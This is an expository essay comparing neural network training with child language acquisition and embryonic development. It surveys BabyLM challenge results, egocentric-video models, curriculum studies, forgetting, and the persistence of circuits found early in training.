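In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, chicks saw only three images of one object, each rotated 15 degrees from the last. Many still learned to recognize it from other viewpoints. This favors substantial built-in structure, since three images leave much about the object undetermined. But in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks that saw objects only as line drawings performed at chance after more than 100 hours,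 so what chicks inherit isn't enough without the right experience.

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* compared networks with 35 chicks from an earlier experiment. The researchers trained the networks on simulated views from inside the chicks' chambers, so that the networks and chicks had similar visual experience. Without labels, the networks learned features that let them recognize the object despite large changes in its appearance. Some learned these features from the timing of the views, since views close together in time usually show the same object.

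Networks with no built-in knowledge of objects could extract what they needed from a very poor environment, which favors learning as the explanation. Matching the data also removes the usual objection that the network saw far more than the animal. The learners still differ, however, because a network may process the same images many times and a chick also has to decide what to approach.

### How much structure to build in

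The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that artificial intelligence needs more innate structure. In a 2018 paper, he examined AlphaZero, a program that its developers presented as learning board games from scratch. He pointed out that the developers had built in the rules and a method for searching through possible moves. He recommended building in more machinery of this kind, including ways to represent objects, places, causes and abstract variables.

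The best-known reply is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that building in human knowledge usually brings quick progress, but general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. Language models support this prediction so far, since they can hold long, coherent conversations with little built-in grammar. The fading advantages of prepared weights are also consistent with it.

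Marcus and Sutton disagree less about AlphaZero than it may seem, because Sutton counts search as a general method. Scaling up models also does not show how much is built into children. Hu and colleagues estimate that language models need 100,000 to a million times as much data as people to reach human-level performance, and while an engineer can often make up for a missing built-in bias by adding more text, a child cannot.

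### From what is learnable to how children learn

The strongest version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument claims that no learner without inborn grammatical knowledge could acquire English from what children hear. A single network could refute this claim if it learned from no more data than a child receives and made the same choices as adults on sentences where the candidate rules give different results. Its success would show that those data and the network's own biases are enough. Every network has biases from its architecture, starting weights and learning rule, but this network's biases would not include a grammar.

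Children might still learn differently, since success at the same task does not imply the same mechanism. Dolphins, for example, find prey by echolocation and sharks by sensing electric fields. Fittschen and colleagues' networks show how hard it can be to tell from a trained network whether a circuit was inherited or learned. After 100 million words, the network that had inherited its induction circuit from the English donor had only about 4% lower perplexity than one that had formed its own.

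The difference between built-in and learned abilities is much clearer early in training, or when the relevant experience is missing. When Wang and Murfet gave no weight to the tokens that reward induction, their ordinary networks almost entirely failed to form induction heads. A network with a handmade induction circuit would have it from the first step, though it might lose the circuit later without practice. To find out whether an ability is built into an animal, a researcher likewise has to test for it before the relevant experience or raise the animal without that experience. Depriving children of language would be unethical, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as the mistakes children make and the order in which they stop making them. If a network reaches adult grammar through different mistakes, the grammar is learnable, but the network is a poor model of how children learn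 it.

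## Training on the amount and kind of data a child gets

A network can count against the strongest poverty-of-the-stimulus argument only if it learns from no more data than a child gets, so researchers need to estimate that amount. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. By age 12 that comes to 24 to 84 million words, which they round up to 100 million. A child hears the first ten million words in two to five years.

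These figures are rough. How much adults speak to children can vary tenfold or more between cultures and social groups. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, put the total at about 50 million words by age five, when children process syntax much as adults do. Even at 7 million words a year, the total by that age would be only 35 million.

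Language models train on far more language than a child gets. BERT trained on over 3 billion words, Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and the open model OLMo3 on 5.9 trillion tokens, which is tens of thousands of times the child's amount.

Researchers call a training set "developmentally plausible" if it resembles the input a child gets. The number of words is the easiest part to match. A dataset could also match the kinds of conversation the words come from, the order in which the child hears them, what the child sees at the time, and the replies the child gets when speaking. Bazin and colleagues found no agreement on how much of this a dataset must match to count as plausible.

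### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on about as much language as a child gets. Its Strict track allows 100 million words and its Strict-Small track 10 million. In the first year, a Loose track also allowed unlimited non-linguistic data, such as music or pictures.

The organizers supply a corpus, but its makeup shows how hard it is to match a child's experience. In 2023, only about 5% of it came from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, while nearly a third was movie subtitles. The 2024 version raised the CHILDES share to 29%, partly by including what the children themselves said. Since 2024, entrants have also been allowed to use their own text. Bazin and colleagues calculate that speech to children made up only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training data.

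Most of the tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to alternative texts. BLiMP, the main grammar test, uses pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model scores a point when it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world in a similar way, and Entity Tracking tests whether a model can identify what is in a box after several moves. (Super)GLUE is a group of tasks, and the model gets further training on each one before being tested on it.

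### What won, and how often it read the text

The results look close to human on BLiMP, a test of grammar. ELC-BERT, which won the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, scored 85% after training on 100 million words and 80% after training on 10 million, compared with 84% for Llama 2. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, scored 86.1% and 81.2%. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, Michael Hu and colleagues (2024) report that the GPT-BERT model trained on 100 million words came within 2.5 points of human performance. But that model scored only 58.4% on EWoK, a test of world knowledge, and most other entries were near chance. Models seem to need much less text to learn grammar than to learn about the world.

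GPT-BERT combines next-token prediction with BERT's task of filling in hidden tokens, which uses the text on both sides. It predicts each hidden token one position early, where a next-token prediction would appear, so the same network can be trained on both tasks. A mix of about one part next-token prediction to seven parts filling in worked well. The best method is therefore less childlike than ordinary next-token prediction, because a child listening to a sentence can't use words that nobody has said yet.

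Models could also stay within the word limits while reading the same text many times. ELC-BERT went through the 10-million-word corpus more than 2,000 times, for a total of over 20 billion words. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need about 2,900 years to hear that many. In 2024, entries that used more computation scored significantly higher, and the organizers suspected that long training partly explained the winners' success.

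They therefore limited total exposure in 2025 to 100 million words for Strict-Small and 1 billion for the other tracks, or about ten passes through the standard corpus. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, no longer found a clear link between computation and score in the two text-only tracks. They gave separate awards for language tasks and for resemblance to human behavior, and retrained GPT-BERT within the new limits as a baseline:

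| Track and award | Winner | Winner's score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, language tasks | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict, human-likeness | CLASS-IT | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| Strict-Small, language tasks | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Strict-Small, human-likeness | MoEP | 31.5 | 19.8 |

Neither winner beat the previous year's method with 100 million words, but there was some progress with 10 million. During training, AMLM-Hard-Decay hides the tokens that the model currently predicts poorly. MoEP divides the work among specialized modules and did especially well at matching the order in which children learn words.

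Adding pictures or conversation has not helped so far. No entry in the image track beat the organizers' baselines in 2024 or 2025. The 2025 interaction track let a larger teacher model respond to what the learner wrote, and the winning model learned from the teacher's scores for its stories. It scored 54.4 on language tasks, against 54.1 for the interactive baseline and 63.0 for the best text-only baseline. These results are better evidence about current training methods than about children, because captioned pictures and scores for stories are poor substitutes for a parent pointing at a dog.

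### The 2026 rules and results

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) kept the exposure limits and merged the image and interaction tracks into the two text tracks. It also added a multilingual track for English, Dutch and Chinese, with 100 million words in total. Languages need different amounts of text to express the same content, so the rules count 105 megabytes of Dutch, for example, as equal to 100 megabytes of English.

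As in 2025, entrants must submit checkpoints. The rules require one after every million words up to 10 million, then every 10 million up to 100 million, then every 100 million up to a billion. A full Strict run therefore gives 28 points on a learning curve, 10 of them in the first 1% of training, when the model changes fastest.

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 42.25 on the Strict-Small leaderboard for a model developed by Qiushi Engine, the team's automated research system. That was the top score as of September 8, 2026, and the best entry from another team scored 41.80. The total score is the average of nine measures, and the top model averaged 53.15 on the seven language measures but only 4.10 on the two that compare it with people. The ten models listed in the paper scored from about 17 to 29 on Entity Tracking. Guessing would score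 about 20 on the 2025 version of that test, which had five possible answers.

Even good models score low on one of the two human measures. It shows how much a model's predictions add to an explanation of people's reading times that already uses factors such as word length. If the predictions raise the explained share of the variation from 20% to 24%, the model scores 5, because 4 is 5% of the 80 percentage points that were unexplained.

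The best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), though entries were still arriving. GPT-BERT had scored over five points higher in 2024, when there was no limit on how many times it could train on the same text.

### Does it matter what the words are about?

Models trained on two corpora of the same size can learn different things. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained the same kinds of model on either the BabyLM corpus or the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The separate pieces of text in the BabyLM corpus average 8.6 words, while the encyclopedia's articles average over a thousand.

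Models trained on the BabyLM corpus scored higher on BLiMP, a grammar test, in all 20 comparisons, while those trained on the encyclopedia scored higher on Entity Tracking in 18. In one set of small models trained on 10 million words, the BabyLM models scored 7.6 points higher on grammar and 19.6 points lower on tracking. With 37 million words, the gaps were 10.6 and 4.9 points. The BabyLM corpus produces 37% more tokens for the same number of words, but the contrast remained when the researchers limited the BabyLM models to the same amount of training. With only two seeds, the size of the tracking advantage is uncertain, but the grammar result is consistent.

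*Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) similarly reports that training on Wikipedia helped models with tasks about meaning in French and English, while training on speech to children helped with grammar when a model learned only one language.

Bazin and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found no consistent benefit from training on speech to children. In one study, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia got the same BLiMP score. Bazin and colleagues argue that if these models learned syntax as infants do, more realistic data should have made a difference, so the two must learn differently. The conclusion may well be right, but the argument depends on BLiMP, which covers adult grammar and might not show a benefit for the sentences that toddlers use.

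Bazin and colleagues make a stronger case about the limits of high scores. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words got only 65% on a test of the rarer constructions that linguists cite in arguments about innateness. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted nor proved those arguments.

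### A child's view of the world

Some researchers train models on video recorded from a child's point of view. Their main source is SAYCam, nearly 500 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. The families recorded about two hours a week, which is less than 3% of a toddler's waking time, assuming 12 waking hours a day. A model trained on these recordings therefore gets much less visual experience than the child did.

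In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) used the recordings to train networks without labels. Orhan and Lake (2024) then trained models on about 200 hours of recordings from one child. Across a range of visual tasks, the best model averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. No one had given the networks a concept of an object, so a general learner can evidently learn a lot from one child's view.

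Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on words as well as images, using 61 hours of video from one child and transcripts of what people said. One part of the model turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another turns an utterance into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less similar if they did not. In the test, the model had to choose which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball". It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 66.7% for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet.

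This is good evidence that ordinary family life contains enough information to connect some common nouns with objects. But the test pictures came from the same child's recordings, so they often showed familiar things in familiar rooms. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) notes that researchers still question how robust and general this learning is. It uses BabyView, a newer collection with more than 800 hours of recordings from 31 children, which should show whether the results depend on one household.

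Another difficulty is that people often talk about things that are out of view. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a built-in tendency to follow objects across frames before attaching words to them, and the model scored 2.6 points higher than Vong's. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) instead used another model, X-CLIP, to select only clips in which the words matched the picture, which left 138 of 478 hours. The learner therefore benefited indirectly from X-CLIP's training data, and a child has no such help.

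*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that the earlier models were trained on the same frames many times in shuffled order, whereas a child experiences events once, in order.

### Starting small

A child's experience also comes in an order, and a 1993 experiment by Jeffrey Elman suggested that this order matters. He trained a small recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a memory of what came before, to predict the next word in artificial sentences. Some contained embedded clauses, as in "girls who chase the dog run", where the verb "run" has to agree with "girls" rather than the nearer "dog". The network failed when Elman trained it on the full mixture of sentences from the beginning, but succeeded when he started with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones.

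Elman's network also succeeded on the full mixture if he limited its memory instead. He first erased the memory after every three or four words, then gradually lengthened the interval. He suggested that a young child's short memory might be an advantage, because it hides long sentences until the child has learned short ones.

In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut tried and failed to reproduce Elman's finding that networks learn better when they start small. Their networks learned at least as well when trained on complex sentences from the start. When the artificial language had more realistic restrictions on which nouns go with which verbs, starting small made learning worse. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full mixture of sentences because its starting weights were too small. If so, the advantage of starting small came from those weights and not from how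 language has to be learned.

Results with language models are mostly consistent with Rohde and Plaut's. In 2023, 13 of the 31 BabyLM teams tried a curriculum, a planned order of training data. They sorted sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, and most got no consistent improvement. Across the 2024 entries, curricula were associated with scores 3.6 points lower, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025, and other methods won again. Bazin and colleagues note that the more successful curricula order the data according to the model's own progress, which is less like a child's changing surroundings and more like a tutor adjusting lessons to what the pupil has learned.

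Teams choose their own methods, so these averages don't isolate the effect of order. *Language Exposure Matters* (Hwang, Edman and Fraser, 2026) tests order in a controlled comparison with English, Dutch and Chinese. Some models trained on a mix of all three languages throughout. Others trained first on one language alone and then on equal amounts of all three. Every model saw each text the same number of times. The mixed order scored higher in all 15 comparisons. With 80% English, the gap was 3.29 points, mostly because the staged model was weaker in Dutch and Chinese.

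Each of the 15 results comes from a single seed, but their consistent direction makes chance an unlikely explanation. A declining learning rate might explain them better. The second stage continued the first stage's learning-rate schedule, so the models may have been first trained on two of their languages when their weights could no longer change much, as in the tests for critical periods.

Some orderings of the training data help with particular skills. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model trained on separate utterances first and whole documents later. The model gained 8.5 points on an extra set of BLiMP tests that includes questions and dialogue, but lost a little on the original set.

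Newborns have blurry vision that sharpens over months. Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognize faces in blurred images, sharp images, or one followed by the other. The network trained on blurred images and then sharp ones recognized faces best across a wide range of blur. Hojin Jang and Frank Tong (2021) found that starting with blurred images had a lasting benefit for recognizing faces but not objects.

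This is compatible with the results of Achille and colleagues, whose networks did worse after an early period of blur. They tested on sharp images, where experience with blur is of little use. Whether a blurred start helps therefore depends on what the learner must recognize later.

### Which words and rules come first

A model might learn things in the same order as a child even if its experience comes in a different order. BabyLM tests this for words. At each checkpoint, the evaluation measures a word's surprisal, which is the model's loss on that word in context. Surprisal falls as the model learns the word, and an S-shaped curve fitted to this fall gives the word an "age" of acquisition. The score is the correlation between these ages and the ages at which children learn the same words, taken from a large database of children's vocabularies. Yang and colleagues point out that the program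 records zero when the correlation is too uncertain, so a zero doesn't mean that the model learned no words.

In 2022, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen, who developed this measure, compared how language models and children learn more than 600 words. A word's frequency had a much larger effect on when models learned it than on when children did. Other features, such as whether the word refers to something concrete, also affected models and children very differently. This may be because a toddler can learn "ball" by playing with one, while a model has only the sentences in which the word occurs. Both models and children were slower to learn words that tend to appear in long utterances.

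In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026), Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues compared when models learn word forms and when they learn meanings. For word forms, they gave the models openings such as "I love" and tracked the probabilities of "books." and "book." across checkpoints. In the Pythia models, the preference for correct forms began to develop within the first 100 million tokens and leveled off between 1 and 10 billion. For meaning, they measured how closely a word's internal representation resembled its final state. This similarity began to rise well after a billion tokens and leveled off after 100 billion. OLMo3 also settled on word forms before meanings.

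The authors conclude that models master morphology (the forms of words) before semantics (their meanings). That would be roughly the reverse of the order in English-speaking children, who use many words meaningfully before they reliably add endings such as the plural "-s". But the study includes no data from children, and its measure of meaning is doubtful because a representation can be useful long before it stops changing, just as a child can know what a dog is and still revise the idea for years. Representations may also settle late partly because the learning rate falls toward the end of training.

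Token counts make the comparison with children even more misleading, because two models trained on the roughly 100 million tokens a 12-year-old has heard can be at very different points in their training. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens in each training step, so it updates its weights fewer than 50 times in its first 100 million tokens. A BabyLM baseline with batches of 131,072 tokens updates its weights over 750 times in the same amount of text.

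The required BabyLM checkpoints come from smaller runs and are a better basis for such comparisons. In 2025, BLiMP scores rose steadily with exposure. Scores on forming the past tense of made-up verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to rise. Preschool children can do this with less exposure, but they have also practiced by speaking.

### Judging a child-scale study

A match is never complete, so it helps to ask which way each difference pushes the result:

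| Difference from a child | Likely effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Repeated passes through the same data | Helps |
| Written words instead of sounds | Helps, because the words are already separated, though tone of voice is lost |
| Use of later words to fill in earlier ones | Helps |
| Data chosen or written by a larger model | Helps |
| No sight, touch or other senses | Mostly hinders |
| Nobody to talk to | Hinders |
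| A small sample of the child's experience | Hinders |

If a model learns an ability even though every difference between it and a child hindered it, the data contain enough to learn that ability, and a child could in principle learn it from them too. If some of the differences helped the model, the conclusion has to mention them. ELC-BERT's score after training on 10 million words shows what a network can learn from reading that text 2,000 times, which is far more repetition than a child gets.

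A model's failure is informative about children when the model had advantages over them. If a model fails to form questions after reading neatly written text ten times, it probably lacks something that children have, which could be an inborn preference for certain rules or a need to ask questions and get answers. We learn little about toddlers when a model without vision misjudges the physical world, because toddlers can see it.

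A researcher who wants to know whether one factor matters, such as speech to children, should change only that factor and train with several seeds. The result then applies to that kind of model. Extending it to children requires the model to predict something about them that its designers did not already know. Vong's model, for example, was hindered by having very little video but helped by written transcripts and repeated frames, so its success doesn't show that infants learn nouns the same way. But one could train a separate model on each BabyView child's recordings, predict which words that child will say first, and compare the predictions with the parents' reports. If a child's own recordings predicted that child's vocabulary no better than another child's recordings did, the model would have missed what makes children differ in which words they say first.

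## Checking where the comparison fails

An embryo differs from a network in training at least as much as a child does. Each difference undermines only the conclusions that depend on embryos and networks being alike in that respect. Six differences are general enough to affect almost every use of the analogy, and researchers have built systems that remove some of them.

### Where the order comes from

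An embryo inherits most of the instructions for building itself, so frog eggs in different ponds still develop into frogs. A transformer gets most of its structure from its training data, which makes training look more like learning than like embryonic development. The sequence of stages in one healthy frog embryo is therefore a fair guide to the sequence in other frogs, but one training run is a poor guide to runs on other data.

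This objection doesn't affect conclusions about runs that share an architecture and a dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that architecture and data explain why their four seeds developed alike, so their version of the analogy doesn't need a genome. The starting weights would be a poor equivalent of a genome anyway. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same random network three times, changing only the tokenizer, the starting token representations and the order of the data. No induction head appeared in the same position in all three runs. When they started from a network already trained on English, three induction heads kept their positions in every run.

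Embryos also depend on more than their genes. In many species the mother distributes proteins and RNA unevenly in the egg, and the embryo uses this pattern to lay out its body. *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation* (Montero, Najarro and colleagues, 2026) modeled this with a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all run the same small network and respond only to their neighbors. A second network generated the grid's starting pattern, and the two networks were trained together to draw 20 emojis. The starting patterns were rough sketches, and a more powerful second network did not make them more like the finished emojis. They seem to have helped by starting the cells where the finished emoji was easier to reach.

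Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, instead compare machine learning to the Modern Synthesis, the 20th-century theory of evolution that combined natural selection with genetics. They argue that both treat adaptation as a slow search over a landscape and ignore how internal structure arises. Biologists have since filled this gap by studying how development shapes evolution, and Erden and Faltings want engineers to redesign AI on the same principles. Their argument assumes that current training lacks these principles, so it doesn't support the claim that training already resembles an embryo's development.

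### Local signals and one global error

A cell responds to the chemicals and contacts that reach it, whereas backpropagation calculates the gradient for every weight in a network from a single number, the loss. Inferences based on a cell's position therefore don't carry over to networks. A cell moved to another part of an early embryo often adopts the fate of its new neighbors, but attention heads in the same layer have no neighbors in this sense, because swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change the network's output.

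The analogy still supports inferences about competition, because parts of a network that share an error can compete to reduce it, as the two pathways did in the critical-period simulations. A defender of the analogy can also argue that the signal is less global than it sounds. In an ordinary layer, a weight's gradient is the activity of the sending neuron multiplied by the error that reaches the receiving neuron, and both depend on the weight's position in the network.

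Neural cellular automata do have local signals. Sato, Masumori and Ikegami (2026), in *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation*, trained 48 of them to grow a lizard, a smiley or a spider web from one cell. Each cell stores 16 numbers and reads only the three-by-three block around it. When all cells updated together, the smiley became less like its target around steps 10 to 15 before it improved. Early groups of similar cells disappeared, and finer, stable groups replaced them, occupying regions of the final picture.

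The automaton forming a picture looks much more like a developing embryo than a loss curve does, but this happens when the trained automaton runs. During training, gradient descent adjusted the rule that all the cells share, using a single error for the whole picture. The result therefore fits Mitchell and Cheney's scheme, in which training corresponds to evolution, and is no evidence that training itself resembles growth.

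### Growing new parts

Embryos grow by cell division, while most networks keep the same units and connections throughout training. Two similar cells may have inherited their state from a common parent, but shared ancestry can't explain why two attention heads in these networks are similar. The idea of differentiation still applies, because parts that exist from the start can become different from each other.

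One reply is to build networks that grow. Zhou (2026), in *Structure as Computation*, simulated a stem cell whose descendants followed gene rules inferred from mouse data. The simulation produced 5,000 cells, of which 85 became mature neurons with 200,400 synapses, or about 28 for every possible connection from one neuron to another. Zhou froze this wiring, trained only the input and output connections, and reached 92% accuracy on handwritten digits after one pass through the data. A random network with as many synapses reportedly learned more slowly. However, the input could also reach the output without passing through the grown wiring, and Zhou reports no test with that wiring removed, so the trained connections alone might account for the result.

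The first of two designs by Erden and Faltings adds parts where training gets stuck. Suppose that two inputs, x₀ and x₁, are each −1 or 1, and the correct output is −x₀x₁. A network with the single connection y = wx₁ has an average loss of

(w² + 1)/2

The best it can do is w = 0, where the four examples pull the weight equally hard in opposite directions. The design then inserts a node that lets x₀ adjust the connection. In a simplified version, the output becomes y = w(1 + vx₀)x₁ and the loss becomes

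(w² + (1 + wv)²)/2

At w = 0 and v = 0 the loss is still 0.5, but this point is now a saddle. Moving to w = 0.5 and v = −1 halves the loss. Erden and Faltings prove that, if resources permit, their network keeps growing until no product of the available inputs correlates with the remaining pulls. They suspect that this guarantees the best possible solution but have not proved it.

The loss landscape of a growing network can also change during training, like Waddington's. Each new node adds dimensions to the landscape, so a point where training had settled can become unstable.

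### Reliability that someone selected for

Natural selection has had many generations to make development reliable. Engineers keep training recipes that work, but a single run hasn't gone through any similar selection. Ten runs that turn out alike under ordinary conditions don't show that an eleventh would recover from an untested disturbance. A measured recovery is still good evidence that training can withstand the disturbance tested, whatever produced the recovery.

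Montero and colleagues trained some growing automata to draw pictures while each cell skipped a quarter of its updates at random. These automata still drew the pictures well when cells skipped three quarters of their updates. Automata trained with perfectly reliable cells did much worse once cells began to skip updates. Training with skipped updates was not enough by itself, since a comparison automaton without a learned starting pattern soon broke down.

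Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, reintroduced selection directly by evolving a compact program that wires a simulated animal's brain as it gains neurons with age. The animal had to turn with moving stripes or swim toward a light. Programs selected only on the youngest brain, or only on the oldest, generally failed at other ages. Programs selected for average performance at three ages usually also produced the behavior at the ages in between.

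The biological comparison would be stronger if engineers chose training recipes by how well runs survive deliberate disturbances. But the wiring in the successful programs changed greatly with age, so even reliable behavior does not show that the underlying structure has stayed the same.

### Where development ends

The last checkpoint of a training run is not a mature form in any biological sense, because training ends when someone decides to stop, whereas an animal's growth leads to an adult form. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Forgetting in Language Models* that the most efficient use of computing power in training takes 7 to 20 tokens per weight. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may use up to 60,000.

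A longer training run can reverse a conclusion. Earlier researchers had stopped training a small transformer after 500,000 steps, before its in-context learning peaked. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes much longer training in the same setting. In-context learning disappeared while the training loss kept falling, even though the ability was sufficient for the task.

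An early lead can also reverse. In the work of Fittschen and colleagues, the English-trained networks led at first, but by 300 million words the networks first trained on brackets were ahead.

This objection doesn't apply to a claim about a particular training step that also reports the trend at that step. Defenders of the comparison can add that some runs do settle. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) identify the strategy that eventually replaces in-context learning in their transformer. It is a hybrid that relies partly on the context and partly on what the weights have memorized. It makes sense to speak of a final form here, but only because they trained the model long enough to find it.

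### What later training overwrites

A liver cell normally remains a liver cell, whereas a network can lose an ability as soon as its training data change. Marek and colleagues trained a transformer with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Training on each new task destroyed its accuracy on the earlier ones. A researcher therefore can't infer from an early checkpoint that a network will keep what it has learned.

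The forgetting disappeared when the network generated its own examples of the old tasks and trained on them alongside the new one. A defender of the comparison could reasonably reply that cells also need continuing activity, such as the Pax6 loop in the lens, to keep their identity. But this training method needs spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights that had already trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

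Forgetting can also be less permanent than it looks. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a transformer two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then trained it on new people whose details overlapped only with those in B. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

They attribute the collapse to a shift shared by all the old facts. Suppose the correct answer to a question from A scores 5, another A answer scores 3 and a B answer scores 4. If the new training adds 3 to every B answer, the B answer wins with 7, but the correct answer still beats the other A answer. Subtracting 3 from every B answer puts the correct answer back in first place. In the trained transformer, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse. The later decline comes from separate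 changes to each fact, which no single correction can undo. Accuracy alone can't show whether knowledge is hidden or gone, so a researcher has to attempt this kind of recovery to find out.

The second design by Erden and Faltings avoids most overwriting by construction. It learns rules about variables that are on or off. When no existing rule explains an output, the system creates one that lists every active input as a condition, then uses later cases to remove the unnecessary conditions. If the output first occurs with inputs 1 and 2 and later with input 1 alone, the rule drops input 2 and still fits the first case. Erden and Faltings prove that this pruning never changes a rule's response to past cases, but the proof does not cover the one step where a rule acquires its exceptions. The design also does not use finely adjusted weights or gradients, so it shows that a learner can avoid overwriting,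 but not that ordinary training can.

### From "it formed early" to "it will last"

Because cell fates are stable and later structures in an embryo often build on earlier ones, a researcher who sees attention heads take on a role early in training may be tempted to infer that they are fundamental and will persist. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this inference by examining how Pythia models choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

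The model with a billion weights got 99% of such pairs right by step 2,000 of 143,000. At that point, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was plural. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so to the end. One of the early heads still played a minor role. None of the 11 models had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

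The neurons that detect plural subjects were more durable than the early heads. Of the 21 that mattered most at step 18,000 in the largest model, 18 were still in the corresponding group at the end, although most had switched to the new head. The researcher's prediction would therefore have failed for the early heads but held for many of the neurons, and knowing when each structure formed doesn't help tell these cases apart.

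A structure that forms early in training can even hurt performance. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and John, named a second time, hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". At step 2,000, a model with 160 million weights gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one only 32% of the time, which is worse than chance. Some attention heads already copied the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses it had barely developed. Replacing the model's internal state at the second "John" with random values raised the log-odds of "Mary" over "John" by 0.92 at step 2,000 but lowered them by 4.13 at the end of training.

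The earlier strategy also does not have to be the foundation for the later one. In the transformer that Singh and colleagues studied, in-context learning could not emerge quickly on its own. It depended on the slow development of the strategy that eventually replaced it, because the two shared some parts.

The inference combines several claims, and each needs its own measurement:

- **The structure matters now.** Let G be the average log-odds of the correct verb over the wrong one. Replace the structure's activity with its average and measure G again. The structure's necessity is (G − G after replacement)/G. In the finished billion-weight model, replacing a circuit of 18 neurons and one head lowered G from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%.
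- **It matters for this ability in particular.** Compare the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size, and from removing the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified circuits made of whole heads and layers in five models. With one of their two methods, removing a task's own circuit cost it only 0.7 percentage points more accuracy than removing another task's. Individual neurons were much more specific.
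- **Other structures depend on it.** Reset it at an early checkpoint, continue training, and see what fails to develop. When Fittschen and colleagues reset the induction circuit and first layer of an English-trained network, only 6% of its head start remained after 30 million more words. Resetting the first layer alone removed 70% of the head start, yet copying that layer into a random network provided only 14%. The layer was necessary but far from sufficient.
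- **It will persist.** Measure its necessity at every later checkpoint, and again after any further training that the model will receive.

The 18-neuron circuit is also evidence against Erden and Faltings's claim that the internal structure of trained networks cannot be analyzed in detail.

The case for developmental interpretability doesn't depend on early structures lasting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the program's central claim is that a network's development can explain properties that are hard to analyze in a single checkpoint. The sentences about Mary and John support this, since the finished model shows no sign that it once preferred the wrong name. However, explaining how a structure arose is different from predicting how long it will last. To test such a prediction, a researcher at step 2,000 could name the heads and neurons expected to persist, before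 looking at any later checkpoint, and then measure how necessary they are at the end of the run in several seeds. If structures chosen for forming early lasted no longer than equally important ones that formed later, knowing that a structure formed early would not improve the prediction.
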